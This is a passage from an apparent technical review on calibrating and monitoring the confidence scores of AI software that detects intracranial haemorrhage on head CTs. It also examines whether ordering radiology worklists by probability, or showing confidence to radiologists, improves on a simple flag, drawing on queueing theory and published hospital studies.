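Temperature scaling pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which suits a network that is too confident in both directions. It assumes that one temperature is right for every scan and that future patients will resemble those in the calibration set. It could not correct the scores near 0.50 in the table above, which should be much lower, because a score of 0.50 stays the same at any temperature. Logistic recalibration could do better because it also shifts all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises, but it needs more data.

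All of these methods keep the scans in the same order, apart from ties. If a scan with a real bleed scored lower than 600 healthy ones, it will not have a higher probability than any of them after calibration. Calibration makes the probabilities accurate on average, but it can't find a bleed that the model overlooked. Calibration matters more when a worklist uses the probabilities directly. *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact* (Baruah and Rathore, 2026), for example, simulates a worklist that orders scans by their calibrated probability of a bleed.

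### The same score in another department

A score calibrated in one department can be far too high in another where bleeds are rarer. Suppose a score of 50% is correct in a department where 40% of studies have a bleed, and a hospital then uses the software in a department where only 5% do. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of a bleed divided by the probability of no bleed.

original odds before the scan: 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667
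odds at a score of 50%: 0.50 / 0.50 = 1
strength of the evidence: 1 / 0.667 = 1.5

new odds before the scan: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
new odds after the scan: 0.053 × 1.5 = 0.079
new probability: 0.079 / 1.079 = 7%

The images provide the same evidence in both places, raising the odds by half, but the starting odds are much lower in the second. A score of 90% would fall to about 42%.

Such a large change in prevalence is realistic. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained models on a public set of head CTs, about 41% of which showed a bleed. At their own institution, Stanford, they found bleeds in 35% of inpatient studies, 9% of outpatient studies and 6.5% of emergency studies. By the same calculation, a score of 50% from a model calibrated at 40% would mean a chance of a bleed of about 44% for an inpatient, 13%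 for an outpatient and 9% for an emergency patient.

The correction assumes that only the mix of patients changes, and that bleeds and healthy brains still produce the same spread of scores. This assumption is often doubtful. Many inpatient scans probably follow up a large bleed that doctors already know about, whereas an emergency patient may have a thin layer of fresh blood that is easy to miss. If the spread of scores does change, the hospital would need a new reliability table from its own scans.

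### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. If they disagree about a scan, its result is less certain. Suppose five models give these scores to two patients:

patient A: 0.47, 0.47, 0.48, 0.49, 0.49
patient B: 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.85, 0.95

Both averages are 0.48. For patient A, the models all score the scan as borderline. For patient B, the models' scores differ widely, which the average does not show. The scan may contain something unusual.

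Converting each model's score to a yes-or-no vote discards near misses, just as a flag does. With a threshold of 0.50, all five models vote "no bleed" for patient A. Their agreement looks like strong evidence of a normal scan, even though every score was within 0.03 of the threshold.

Most ways of measuring a model's uncertainty require its training data, internal weights or intermediate outputs, which manufacturers do not provide. Fang and colleagues at Stanford designed a voting ensemble that needs only a yes-or-no answer from the commercial product it checks. They trained five neural networks on up to 18,370 public head CTs. Each network classifies a new scan as showing a bleed or not, and the share that agree with the product measures confidence in the product's result.

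Adding networks generally improved detection of the product's errors, and four or five were enough. Adding training scans also generally helped, up to about 10,000. But at a prevalence of 5%, large networks trained on the full dataset did worse than small ones trained on a twentieth of it. Fang and colleagues suspect that the large networks had adapted too closely to the 41% prevalence in their training data.

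An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* compares the method to a real-time second opinion, but all five networks in the ensemble were trained on the same public dataset. The commercial product's manufacturer does not disclose its training data, so the product may have been trained on that dataset too.

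### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right answer. For a head CT, the set might be "bleed", "no bleed" or both. A simple version with a 95% guarantee works like this:

1. Collect scans with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. For each scan, calculate how badly the model's probability fitted the truth. If it gave the correct answer 90%, the misfit is 0.10.
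3. Find the misfit that 95% of these scans do not exceed, with a small correction for the number of scans. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new scan, keep every answer with a misfit of 0.70 or less.

A scan with a 48% probability of bleeding has a misfit of 0.52 for "bleed" and 0.48 for "no bleed". Both answers stay in the set, so the result is uncertain. If the probability is 2%, the misfit for "bleed" is 0.98, and only "no bleed" stays in the set.

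The guarantee holds however accurate the model is, because a poor model leaves both answers in the set more often. But it requires the new scans to be exchangeable with the calibration scans, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of patients, scanners and diseases. If the calibration scans came from inpatients, the guarantee does not apply to scans from the emergency department.

Even a valid guarantee can be useless for triage. If 10% of patients have a bleed, software that always answered "no bleed" would be right 90% of the time, so it would satisfy a 90% guarantee while missing every bleed. Gamble and colleagues avoid this with Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each group separately. Their groups are the presence and the absence of each of five types of bleed, so patients with a bleed have their own guarantee. At 95%, that guarantee would still allow the software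 to miss five bleeds in 100, as many as in the worked example.

Radiologists looking at an unflagged study need to know how often patients have a bleed when the software's only answer is "no bleed". A guarantee about all patients, or about all patients with a bleed, does not provide this rate. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* similarly warns that the errors of large medical AI models can concentrate among the patients whom doctors select for action, even when average accuracy is high. Jessica (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, expects that people will commonly misread conformal guarantees, as they do p-values and confidence intervals.

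#### Conformal triage of head CTs

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, a 2024 preprint by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, describes a method that sorts imaging studies into high-risk and low-risk groups and marks the rest as uncertain. The high-risk group must reach a chosen positive predictive value, and the low-risk group a chosen negative predictive value.

A hospital could use the reliability table to choose the cutoff below which patients count as low-risk. Suppose it wants to be 95% sure that no more than 1% of these patients have a bleed. With a cutoff of 0.50, the low-risk group has five bleeds in 806 studies, or 0.6%, but with so few bleeds the true rate could be as high as 1.3%, which is over the 1% limit. With a cutoff of 0.30, the group has one bleed in 700 studies, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%, which is within the limit. The hospital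 would therefore use 0.30 and class the 106 studies between 0.30 and 0.50 as uncertain.

A stricter target needs far more data. To be 95% sure that no more than one low-risk patient in 1,000 has a bleed, the hospital would need about 3,000 low-risk studies with no bleeds.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method at Massachusetts General Hospital with a model that detects bleeds and other serious abnormalities on head CTs. They took labels for 9,122 consecutive exams from radiology reports and used 3,000 of the exams for calibration. With targets of 90% for positive predictive value and 95% for negative predictive value, the method classed 14% of the studies as uncertain. It produced eight false positives, compared with 233 for a single threshold.

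Some of that improvement came from moving real abnormalities out of the high-risk group. False positives fell from 233 (45% of flagged studies) to eight (5%), so the number of correctly flagged patients must have fallen from about 285 to about 150. Most of the patients no longer correctly flagged presumably went into the uncertain group, so radiologists would have to read that group promptly. The 95% target is also loose for reassurance. It allows one abnormality in 20 low-risk studies, whereas the worked example has one missed bleed in 161 unflagged studies.

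The team also tested the method on 827 exams that a neuroradiologist with over 30 years of experience had carefully labelled. On these exams, the positive predictive value met its target but the negative predictive value did not. The preprint's explanation is that the ordinary reports used for calibration had probably missed some abnormalities that the careful reading found, which made the model's negative results look more reliable than they were.

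Any measure of confidence based on routine reports can miss errors, because when the software and the radiologist both miss a bleed, the hospital records a correct negative. In the reliability table, one such patient among the 700 would raise the true rate of bleeds from 0.14% to 0.29%. If radiologists do relax when they see no flag, the reports will hide more of the software's misses, and its confidence will seem better justified.

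### Do missed bleeds get low confidence?

Suppose the software in the worked example marks 80 of the 806 unflagged studies as uncertain. If those 80 include four of the five missed bleeds, a second look at them would find a bleed in one study out of 20. If they include only one, a second look would find a bleed in one out of 80. Radiologists could then be falsely reassured about the other four, which would be among the 726 studies that the software had in effect labeled safe.

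Even the second split is better than marking studies at random, which would find about one bleed in 161, but it leaves most of the missed patients unmarked.

#### Würzburg

The closest real test is *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University Hospital of Würzburg. It evaluated a Siemens Healthineers prototype on 2,960 head CTs, of which 314 showed a bleed. The prototype is based on a marketed product that displays "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed", and it adds a confidence score from 50% to 100%. The score combines a calibrated measure of distance from the threshold with an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty.

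The prototype missed 20 bleeds and raised 101 false alarms. Tombach and colleagues then treated every result with a confidence below 60% as suspicious. This added 73 scans for review and found three more bleeds, or about one in 24. The remaining misses, 16 according to the text, all had a confidence of at least 60%. (Twenty minus three is 17, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The yield is close to that of the better hypothetical split, but the share of misses not caught is closer to that of the worse one. About five in six missed bleeds would have looked reasonably safe. A higher cut-off would catch more of them but require more reviews.

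The Würzburg team also chose 60% after trying cut-offs from 55% to 100% on the same scans, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. A radiologist rechecked a scan only when the AI and the original report disagreed, so any bleed that both missed counts as a correct negative.

#### Stanford

Fang and colleagues tested their ensemble on 2,919 head CTs, 1,315 of them with a bleed. The FDA-cleared product missed 532 of the bleeds, or 40%, a much poorer result than the 5% assumed in the worked example. These are the studies that it left unflagged:

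| Votes of the five networks | No bleed | Missed bleed | Share with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree with the product | 847 | 117 | 12% |
| At least one disagrees | 697 | 415 | 37% |

(The paper calls these studies "ICH negative", using the abbreviation for intracranial haemorrhage. The totals add up only if this refers to the product's result and not to the true diagnosis.)

Disagreement identified 78% of the missed bleeds. For the other 117, all five networks agreed with the product that there was no bleed. According to Fang and colleagues, the cases that both the ensemble and the product got wrong mostly involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. Agreement was higher for larger bleeds. The ensemble is therefore most likely to fail on the small bleeds that a hurried radiologist might also overlook.

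The shares in the table are high because 45% of the patients had a bleed. If the networks' outputs followed the same pattern at the 10% prevalence of the worked example, the chance of a bleed in an unflagged study would be 1.8% when all the networks agreed and 7.5% when they did not. But at least one network would disagree on nearly half of the unflagged studies, which is too many for disagreement to be a useful warning.

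The Stanford team therefore reserved its low-confidence label for unflagged studies on which all five networks voted for a bleed. It calculated that this was worthwhile at a prevalence of 30% but not at 15% or 5%, where the burden of false alarms equalled or outweighed the gain in accuracy. At 5%, the reported rates imply about 14 false alarms and four corrected misses per 1,000 unflagged studies.

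That seems worthwhile for triage, despite the paper's conclusion. One marked study in four or five would contain a bleed, and a missed bleed does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. The radiologist has to read all 1,000 studies anyway. However, about 18 of the 22 missed bleeds would not get the label, and the calculation assumes that radiologists correct every error they are alerted to.

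This table compares the marks. The Stanford figures are adjusted to a prevalence of 10%, and those in the last row are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's accuracy rates.

| Mark | Unflagged studies marked | Missed bleeds marked | Marked studies per bleed found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, better split | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Hypothetical, worse split | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| Würzburg, confidence below 60% | 3% | about 15% | 24 |
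| Stanford, any network disagrees | 47% | 78% | 13 |
| Stanford, all five disagree | 2% | about 19% | 3 |

The two hospitals' results do not show which method is better, because the Stanford product missed so many bleeds that even a crude check would find some. A more accurate product would probably miss only the harder ones. But at both hospitals, a mark selective enough for routine use caught fewer than one in five missed bleeds.

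#### Scans on which radiologists disagree

Gamble and colleagues report a much better result, but for a different task. They tested whether conformal prediction could identify the images on which radiologists disagreed, using 491 head CTs from New Delhi that three senior radiologists had read. It identified 6,837 of 6,856 such images (99.7%) and wrongly marked none of the 1,545 test images on which the radiologists agreed.

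Radiologists can disagree about an image that the AI gets right. The comparison left out scans that all three radiologists had judged free of bleeding, so it does not show how many normal scans the method would mark as difficult. Gamble and colleagues chose their cut-offs using the 1,545 test images, which may partly explain why there were no false marks. Images from the same scan are also similar, so 6,856 images provide much less evidence than 6,856 patients would.

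### Unfamiliar scanners and patients

A model's confidence can be highest on the scans where it is least justified. A network with two possible answers has to divide its score between "bleed" and "no bleed", even if the scan is unlike anything in its training data. Gamble and colleagues warn that errors become more likely as scans differ more from the training data, and that patient movement or implanted devices can be enough to cause this. Uncalibrated scores make the problem worse.

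Conformal methods offer no protection here if the calibration scans came from the old setting. An ensemble may help, because networks with different designs can respond differently to an unfamiliar image, but the networks can also all misclassify the same unfamiliar artefact as normal tissue.

The Würzburg scans all came from one scanner model and one standard protocol. Tombach and colleagues acknowledge that the software may do worse with more varied images and that other hospitals would have to reassess the confidence cut-off. A hospital with four types of scanner should ideally have a reliability table for each, but that would split an already small number of missed bleeds across four tables.

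A rule for judging confidence can also become less reliable within a single hospital. At Massachusetts General, an expert had devised a rule for the same model by hand. It classed a study as positive if at least three image slices scored 0.9 or more, as negative if no more than one slice scored above 0.6, and otherwise as uncertain. *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm* (Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2023) had described an earlier approach of this kind at the hospital. The expert's rule had a positive predictive value of 92% on the 827 carefully labelled exams but only 70% on the larger set. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute the drop to a shift in the patient population, although the differences in labelling may have contributed.

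A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 5%, and 50 of them have a bleed, so the score matches the overall rate. If 36 of those bleeds are in a group of 900 patients and 14 are in a group of 100, the true chance is 4% in the larger group and 14% in the smaller. Kocak cites a large study in which chest X-ray models systematically underdiagnosed disease in female and Black patients. For such patients, a low score could be falsely reassuring even if the hospital's reliability table looked perfect.

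### Drift over time

Calibration can also worsen when a hospital's scanners, protocols or patients change. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose recalibrating with recent local exams, which does not require retraining the model. Someone still has to establish the correct diagnosis for those exams, and the result at Massachusetts General shows how important it is to do this carefully.

Many hospitals may not notice the decay. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* reports that many radiology AI systems run with limited monitoring, which leaves clinicians to work out which results are reliable. Counting misses is a slow way to detect a change. If the software began to miss ten bleeds per 1,000 studies instead of five, even a hospital that found every miss would have only moderate evidence of a change after 1,000 studies. The old rate would produce ten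 or more misses about 3% of the time by chance.

Fang and colleagues suggest tracking how often the ensemble agrees with the product each day, week or month. This doesn't require diagnoses, so a sudden drop in agreement could alert the hospital long before it had counted enough misses to detect a problem. But agreement could also fall because the hospital had started to treat more patients with small bleeds, even if the software worked as well as before. Agreement could also remain high if a new scanner caused the product and the ensemble to make the same mistakes. The hospital would have to review a sample of scans, including some on which every model agreed, to find out whether the product had become less accurate.

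Software updates can change a model's performance. Tombach and colleagues processed 996 scans with both an early prototype and a newer version, and found that sensitivity for bleeds rose from 78% to 88% while specificity fell from 97.5% to 95%. A confidence cut-off or reliability table made for the prototype would not apply to the newer version.

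## Does ordering the worklist by probability work better than a flag?

A worklist can use a model's confidence without showing it to radiologists. If software flags every study with at least a 35% chance of a bleed, a study at 30% and a study at 0.1% both go unflagged and wait in order of arrival. A worklist sorted by probability would put the study at 30% just behind those at 35% or above, and the study at 0.1% near the end.

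Theory and simulations mostly favour sorting by probability over using a flag. The extra benefit goes mainly to patients whose bleed the software scored just below the flag threshold, but a patient whose bleed it gave a very low probability can wait far longer than under a flag.

### The cost of a minute's delay

The cμ rule is a standard way to decide which job to do next in operations research, the study of how to run services efficiently. The server takes the job with the highest product of c, the cost of each minute the job waits, and μ, the speed at which the server finishes such jobs. This minimizes the total cost if each job's cost rises in proportion to its wait, according to *Scheduling with Uncertain Holding Costs and its Application to Content Moderation* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025).

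Take a head CT that needs ten minutes of reading and a trauma scan that needs thirty, with invented units of harm:

head CT: 3 units per minute × 1/10 = 0.30
trauma scan: 6 units per minute × 1/30 = 0.20

If the radiologist reads the head CT first, the trauma patient waits ten extra minutes, which adds 60 units of harm. If the radiologist reads the trauma study first, the head CT patient waits thirty extra minutes, which adds 90 units. The head CT goes first, even though it is less urgent, because it is much quicker to read.

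On a real worklist nobody knows which patients have a bleed, so the rule has to use an expected cost:

expected cost per minute = cost of delaying any patient + probability of a bleed × extra cost if there is one

If all studies take equally long to read and only one finding matters, the worklist is in order of that finding's probability. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, because any score that ranks the studies correctly produces the same queue.

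### What the theorems prove

The main result on ordering by probability comes from *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009). The paper models a queue with two types of customer, where the server sees only the probability that each customer is of the more important type. If waiting costs are linear, adding priority classes lowers the total cost, and always serving the customer with the highest probability lowers it further than any finite number of classes. A flag creates only two classes, so under these assumptions it is worse than sorting by probability.

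The result depends heavily on the assumption that costs rise linearly with the wait. Argon and Ziya also simulated costs that rise with the square of the wait, so a two-hour wait is four times as bad as a one-hour wait. Serving customers with the highest signal first then performed poorly, because it leaves some customers waiting a very long time. Sorting customers into two priority classes worked well, and so did an extension of the generalized cμ rule, which accounts for how much the next minute of waiting would cost given how long a job has already waited.

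In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) adapted the generalized rule to a classifier that makes mistakes. Their version corrects for the classifier's error rates, so in the worked example a flagged study would count as 49% of a bleed and an unflagged one as 0.6%, instead of 100% and 0%. They proved that, for a single server near full capacity, this keeps the total harm from waiting close to the lowest possible if each further minute of waiting adds more harm than the last. They also recommend choosing between models by simulating their effect on the queue, since two models with the same accuracy can lead to different decisions.

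A much older idea, from Van der Zee and Theil's *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (1961), is to add a third, "mixed" class for customers whose probability of being important falls within a middle range. The limits of the range depend on arrival rates and service times. When Li and Glazebrook (2011) reviewed the subject, they found only this paper and Argon and Ziya's on classification errors in such queues.

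#### A rule for radiologists who can switch studies

Cho, Henderson and Shmoys (2022), in *Scheduling with Predictions*, applied the theory to radiology. In their model, a radiologist learns partway through a reading whether the case is urgent, and can set a routine one aside to look for urgent ones. The question is when to open another study and when to go back and finish. The answer is a cutoff, β, for the next study's probability of being urgent:

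β = [a / (1 − a)] × [routine cost / (urgent cost − routine cost)]

Here a is the fraction of the reading a radiologist must finish to learn whether the case is urgent. In one of the paper's examples, a is 0.4 and delay is 20 times as harmful to an urgent patient as to a routine one, which gives a cutoff of 3.5%.

In the worked example, a radiologist who sees only a flag would estimate a 0.6% chance of a bleed for every unflagged study and finish the routine readings first. With the scores, the radiologist can see that the 106 borderline studies have a 3.8% chance, just over the cutoff, and should open them before finishing the routine ones.

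Cho and colleagues proved that this rule is the best possible, with a flag or with probabilities, if all studies are waiting at the start, take equally long to read and lose no time to interruptions. The rule also performed well in their simulations with studies arriving over time, but they have not proved that it is the best possible in that case.

Their results also limit how much sorting can help overall. With the same 20-to-1 urgency weights and the worked example's error rates, reading all flagged studies before unflagged ones makes the total urgency-weighted completion time at most 28% higher than it would be with perfect knowledge. Better probabilities could therefore cut this total by at most about a fifth, though the saving for a few patients could be much larger.

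### A middle group in the worked example

The table applies the earlier queueing formulas to the invented scores from the reliability table. As before, there is one radiologist, reads take ten minutes and traffic intensity is 0.8. The radiologist interrupts a read whenever a higher-priority study arrives. Waits are averages in minutes.

| Patients | First in, first out | Flag | Three groups | Sorted by score |
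|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (194) | 40 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Borderline, 0.30 to 0.50 (106) | 40 | 49 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Below 0.30 (700) | 40 | 49 | 56 | 56 |
| The lowest score of all | 40 | 49 | 56 | 240 |
| All patients with a bleed (100) | 40 | 4.2 | 2.5 | about 2.0 |

The flag alone accounts for most of the reduction in waiting time for patients with a bleed. Adding a middle group cuts their average wait by less than two more minutes, but four of the five patients the flag missed wait under six minutes instead of 49. The 700 patients with low scores, one of whom has a bleed, wait seven minutes longer as a result.

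Full sorting adds very little to this and creates a severe risk at the bottom of the list. The figure of 2.0 assumes that the one bleed among the low scores sits at an average position. If that scan had the lowest score of all, the patient would wait four hours, and the average for all patients with a bleed would rise to 3.8 minutes, nearly as long as with the flag. (A radiologist who always finished the current study first would still take more than three hours to reach this scan.)

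However, sorting by probability shortens the average wait for missed bleeds if the model ranks them any better than chance among the unflagged studies. A missed bleed waits less than it would in a flag-based worklist as long as it scores higher than about a third of those studies.

The Würzburg results suggest that the middle group might help less than the table implies. Marking about 3% of unflagged studies there caught only about 15% of the missed bleeds. If the middle group had those shares in the same queue, the average wait for patients with missed bleeds would fall only from 49 minutes to 44. Most of them would still be in the last group and would wait slightly longer than before.

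### Simulations with real scans and patients

Baruah and Rathore have come closest to testing this on real head CTs. They trained models to detect bleeds on individual slices from a public RSNA dataset, then combined the slice scores into one score per examination. They calibrated these scores, used them to order a simulated reading queue, and compared the results with first in, first out. In their abstract, they describe the reduction in median time to reading as "substantial" for bleeds and the delay to other studies as "minimal", but give no figures in minutes.

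The reduction varied with the model's ability to rank scans, the arrival rate, staffing, prevalence and calibration. The effect of calibration is surprising because most calibration corrections don't change the order of scans in a queue sorted by one score. Calibration could have an effect if it created ties or if the simulation also used a cutoff.

Comparing sorting with first in, first out cannot show whether sorting beats a flag, because in the worked example both sorting and a flag cut the average wait for patients with a bleed from 40 minutes to less than five. The median wait also doesn't reflect the longest waits, since it would be just as low if the 5% of patients whose bleeds the software missed waited all night. Thompson and colleagues' FDA model cannot compare the two methods either, because it uses only binary outputs. Baruah and Rathore have released their software, so other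 researchers could add a flag and a middle group to the comparison and report the longest waits.

A Stanford simulation does report long waits, but for the CT scanner rather than for a radiologist to read the scan. According to DI Europe's *AI-Driven Triage Shortens CT Delays for Urgent Emergency Cases*, the team trained a model on nearly 314,000 emergency visits to predict, when a doctor orders a CT, how likely the scan is to show something that needs action. The team then used these predictions to reorder the scanner queue in a simulation of almost 21,000 examinations.

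| Change from first in, first out | Scans with an actionable finding | Other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 10.75 minutes shorter | 5.8 minutes shorter |
| 90th-percentile wait | 43.36 minutes shorter | 14.46 minutes longer |

Even among patients with nothing urgent, the median wait fell, though the long waits grew longer. Sorting tends to have this effect because it concentrates the delay on the patients at the bottom of the list. The sorted queue achieved 80% to 87% of the benefit of perfect predictions, but the model used information available before the scan, so these figures may not apply to scores based on images.

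Two other head CT projects used simulated worklists. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm can triage head CT exams for urgent review* describes an early proposal to order studies by their probability of a critical finding. RSNA's *Detection of Acute or Subacute Hemorrhage on Noncontrast CT Head Scans* describes a prototype with a confidence score based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when two answers are equally likely. The prototype reduced average turnaround time in simulation.

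That kind of confidence is different from the probability of a bleed. A scan scored 0.97 and a scan scored 0.02 can both have high confidence, one as a positive and the other as a negative. A worklist sorted by confidence alone would put them side by side. The prototype's developers also rescaled its scores to make the threshold 0.5, so a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance of a bleed.

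### Keeping low-ranked studies moving

Baltruschat and colleagues' cap on waiting time helps a study at the bottom of the list only once it reaches the limit, but under the generalized cμ rule a study's priority rises continuously as it waits.

If waiting harms only patients with a bleed, and that harm rises with the square of the wait, a study's priority is its probability of a bleed multiplied by the time it has waited. A typical flagged study has a priority of about 2.45 after five minutes (0.49 × 5). A borderline study would take 65 minutes to reach the same priority, and one from the lowest group would take almost 29 hours.

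The result changes greatly if the worklist also allows for conditions that the software can't detect. If a minute's delay harms the average patient without a bleed 1% as much as it harms a patient with one, the 29 hours fall to about three and a half. This allowance protects patients with tumours and fractures, as well as those whose bleeds the software confidently missed, without requiring the software to identify them.

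Cai and Zychlinski combine several of these ideas in *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025), which models multiple radiologists checking separate queues of AI-positive and AI-negative cases. Their priority rule accounts for the AI's sensitivity and specificity and for the harm from each type of error. They also limit waiting times so that patients the AI classed as negative don't wait too long.

In their model, radiologists spend more time on cases that the AI misclassified, because its answer anchors their thinking. This can change which queue should come first. The assumption is plausible for a false alarm, where a radiologist may search at length for a bleed that isn't there. It is more doubtful for a missed finding, because radiologists in the reading-time experiments read faster when the AI reported nothing.

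A patient's condition can also change while the scan waits. Gocmen and colleagues show that the standard rules can fail when the harm from delay is uncertain and becomes clearer with time. For example, some social media videos soon stop attracting views while others go viral, so it can be better to review a steadily viewed post first and wait to see whether the video spreads. In their simulations, allowing for this reduced views of rule-breaking content by 2.6% to 8.5%. Waiting to learn more is easier to defend for a video than for a patient with a possible bleed, but a worklist could still move a study up when a nurse records that the patient has become drowsy.

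### One scale for several findings

Most worklists mix many kinds of study. In an article reported by Health Imaging, Stacy O'Connor and Manav Bhalla of the Medical College of Wisconsin asked whether a head CT with a suspected bleed should go ahead of a chest X-ray with both a suspected pneumothorax and suspected pneumonia. They concluded that hospitals will need a way to decide which algorithm's finding takes priority, and that the decision should also take into account the type of patient and the time since the scan.

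The cμ rule gives a reading order if someone specifies how much harm delay causes for each condition. Suppose each minute of delay causes 10 units of harm for a bleed, 8 for a pneumothorax and 1 for pneumonia. The head CT has a 60% chance of a bleed and takes ten minutes to read. The chest X-ray has a 30% chance of a pneumothorax and a 70% chance of pneumonia, and takes two minutes.

head CT: (0.60 × 10) / 10 = 0.60
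chest X-ray: (0.30 × 8 + 0.70 × 1) / 2 = 1.55

The chest X-ray goes first. But if the pneumothorax detector is badly calibrated and the true chance is 3%, the chest X-ray's priority falls to 0.47 and the head CT should go first. Calibration matters much more here than in a queue with one detector, because an overconfident detector moves the studies it scores ahead of the others.

The harms are even harder to establish than the probabilities. In the Hamburg simulation, two radiologists ranked the findings by urgency, but a ranking doesn't show whether a 5% chance of a pneumothorax should outrank a certain pleural effusion. Baltruschat and colleagues also did not consider the effect of several findings at once. Cho and colleagues report that radiologists at Weill Cornell Medical Center in New York use four levels of urgency, including one for results that the doctor must receive within four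 hours. Deadlines like these may be easier to agree on than units of harm. More levels of urgency also make scheduling harder in theory, because a rule that is optimal for two levels can fail with three.

Probability can also be a poor guide to urgency among scans with the same finding. A large bleed that doctors are already treating may score 0.99, while a thin new one scores 0.55. With a flag, the two scans wait in order of arrival. Sorting by score puts the known bleed first, although reporting it earlier may change nothing. Urgency depends on the harm an earlier reading could prevent, so the worklist would need to record which patients already have a diagnosis.

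### Evidence from hospitals

No hospital appears to have published a prospective test of a radiology worklist ordered by probability. The closest is the Singapore study, in which software sorted chest X-rays into four levels according to the findings it detected. It rated an X-ray critical if it detected a pneumothorax or free air in the abdomen. Nodules and fluid around the lung were among the urgent findings, and scarring and calcification were among the non-urgent ones. The software applied fixed thresholds for each finding, so a score just below the threshold for pneumothorax did not raise an X-ray's priority.

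Mean turnaround time in the AI-assisted session was 42 minutes for critical X-rays, 79 for urgent, 83 for non-urgent and 88 for normal ones. The last three would probably be further apart if everyone had worked strictly down a single list, though reading sessions of different lengths could blur the differences. Sridharan and colleagues did not compare the four levels with a simple flag, and the drafted reports make it harder to compare this session with the first.

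Live tests of flags at least show that a scan's position on the list matters. Health Imaging reports that in research by O'Neill and colleagues, pop-up notifications for suspected bleeds had no effect on waits, but moving the head CTs up the list reduced the wait from 15.75 minutes to 12.01.

A probability also has to arrive before the radiologist opens the study. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022), in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, note that triage takes time and makes errors, so it isn't always clear when a service should use it. At the health system where nearly all of the median radiologist's alerts came after the scan was open, a probability would almost always have arrived too late to change the reading order.

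Hiding the score from radiologists may not stop it from influencing them. A radiologist who knows that the list runs from highest to lowest probability can guess that the last twenty studies are probably normal. Full sorting therefore reveals a rough version of the score to everyone who uses the list, and it is most reassuring about the patients who have already waited longest. If the list is divided into three groups instead, a radiologist can infer much less about any one study in the last group.

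## Does showing confidence to radiologists reduce over-reliance?

Sorting a worklist by probability changes when radiologists read a study, and showing them the probability could also change how carefully they read it. If radiologists saw the head CT's score of 0.48, or a "near threshold" label, they might search it more carefully than a scan with a score of 0.02.

The hypothesis is that radiologists who see calibrated confidence will scrutinize doubtful negatives more closely, find more of the bleeds that the software missed among them, and lose little time on the other studies. In the worked example, the doubtful negatives are the 106 unflagged studies scored between 0.30 and 0.50. One extra minute on each would add 106 minutes to about 10,000 minutes of reading. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, this would raise the average wait from 40 minutes to almost 43, a small delay that would affect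 everyone on the list.

The display could also increase missed bleeds overall if radiologists read the other 700 unflagged studies less carefully and missed more additional bleeds there than the additional bleeds they caught among the 106.

A direct test would have radiologists read the same scans with the same AI, once with only the flag and once with the flag and the AI's confidence. They would also read the scans without AI, to measure how much they over-relied on the flag alone. The scans would have to include bleeds that the software narrowly missed and bleeds that it missed with high confidence, on a worklist where most unflagged studies are normal.

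Such an experiment would be large. Suppose radiologists find 60% of the narrowly missed bleeds with the flag alone and 80% with the confidence shown. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 80 readings of such bleeds in each condition. At four such bleeds per 1,000 studies, that requires about 20,000 studies per condition. Adding missed bleeds would make the experiment smaller, but radiologists might notice how often the AI was wrong and take more care than they would at work.

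None of the closest experiments fully tests whether showing confidence to radiologists reduces over-reliance. Those that compared a plain alert with a graded one used students and pilots, and those with radiologists mostly compared AI with no AI.

### Graded alarms in a simulated factory

A likelihood alarm shows its user how probable a problem is instead of only sounding or staying silent. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested one with people doing a tracking task while watching a numerical display for signals. They concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Their alarm also had two levels of certainty for "no signal". Most later designs grade only the alerts, which is like giving confidence scores for flagged studies but not for unflagged ones.

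*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared alarm systems with two, three and four states. In the experiment, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. They had to decide which containers to repair while also solving subtraction problems, and the alarm system was their only source of information about each container. Of every 100 containers, each system gave 32 a green light and the other 68 some kind of alert.

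| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Alerts that were correct | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three states than with two, and fewest with four. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Missed faults did not differ significantly between the systems, although the rates in the table imply about 14 misses with two states, 12 with three and 10 with four. An experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit.

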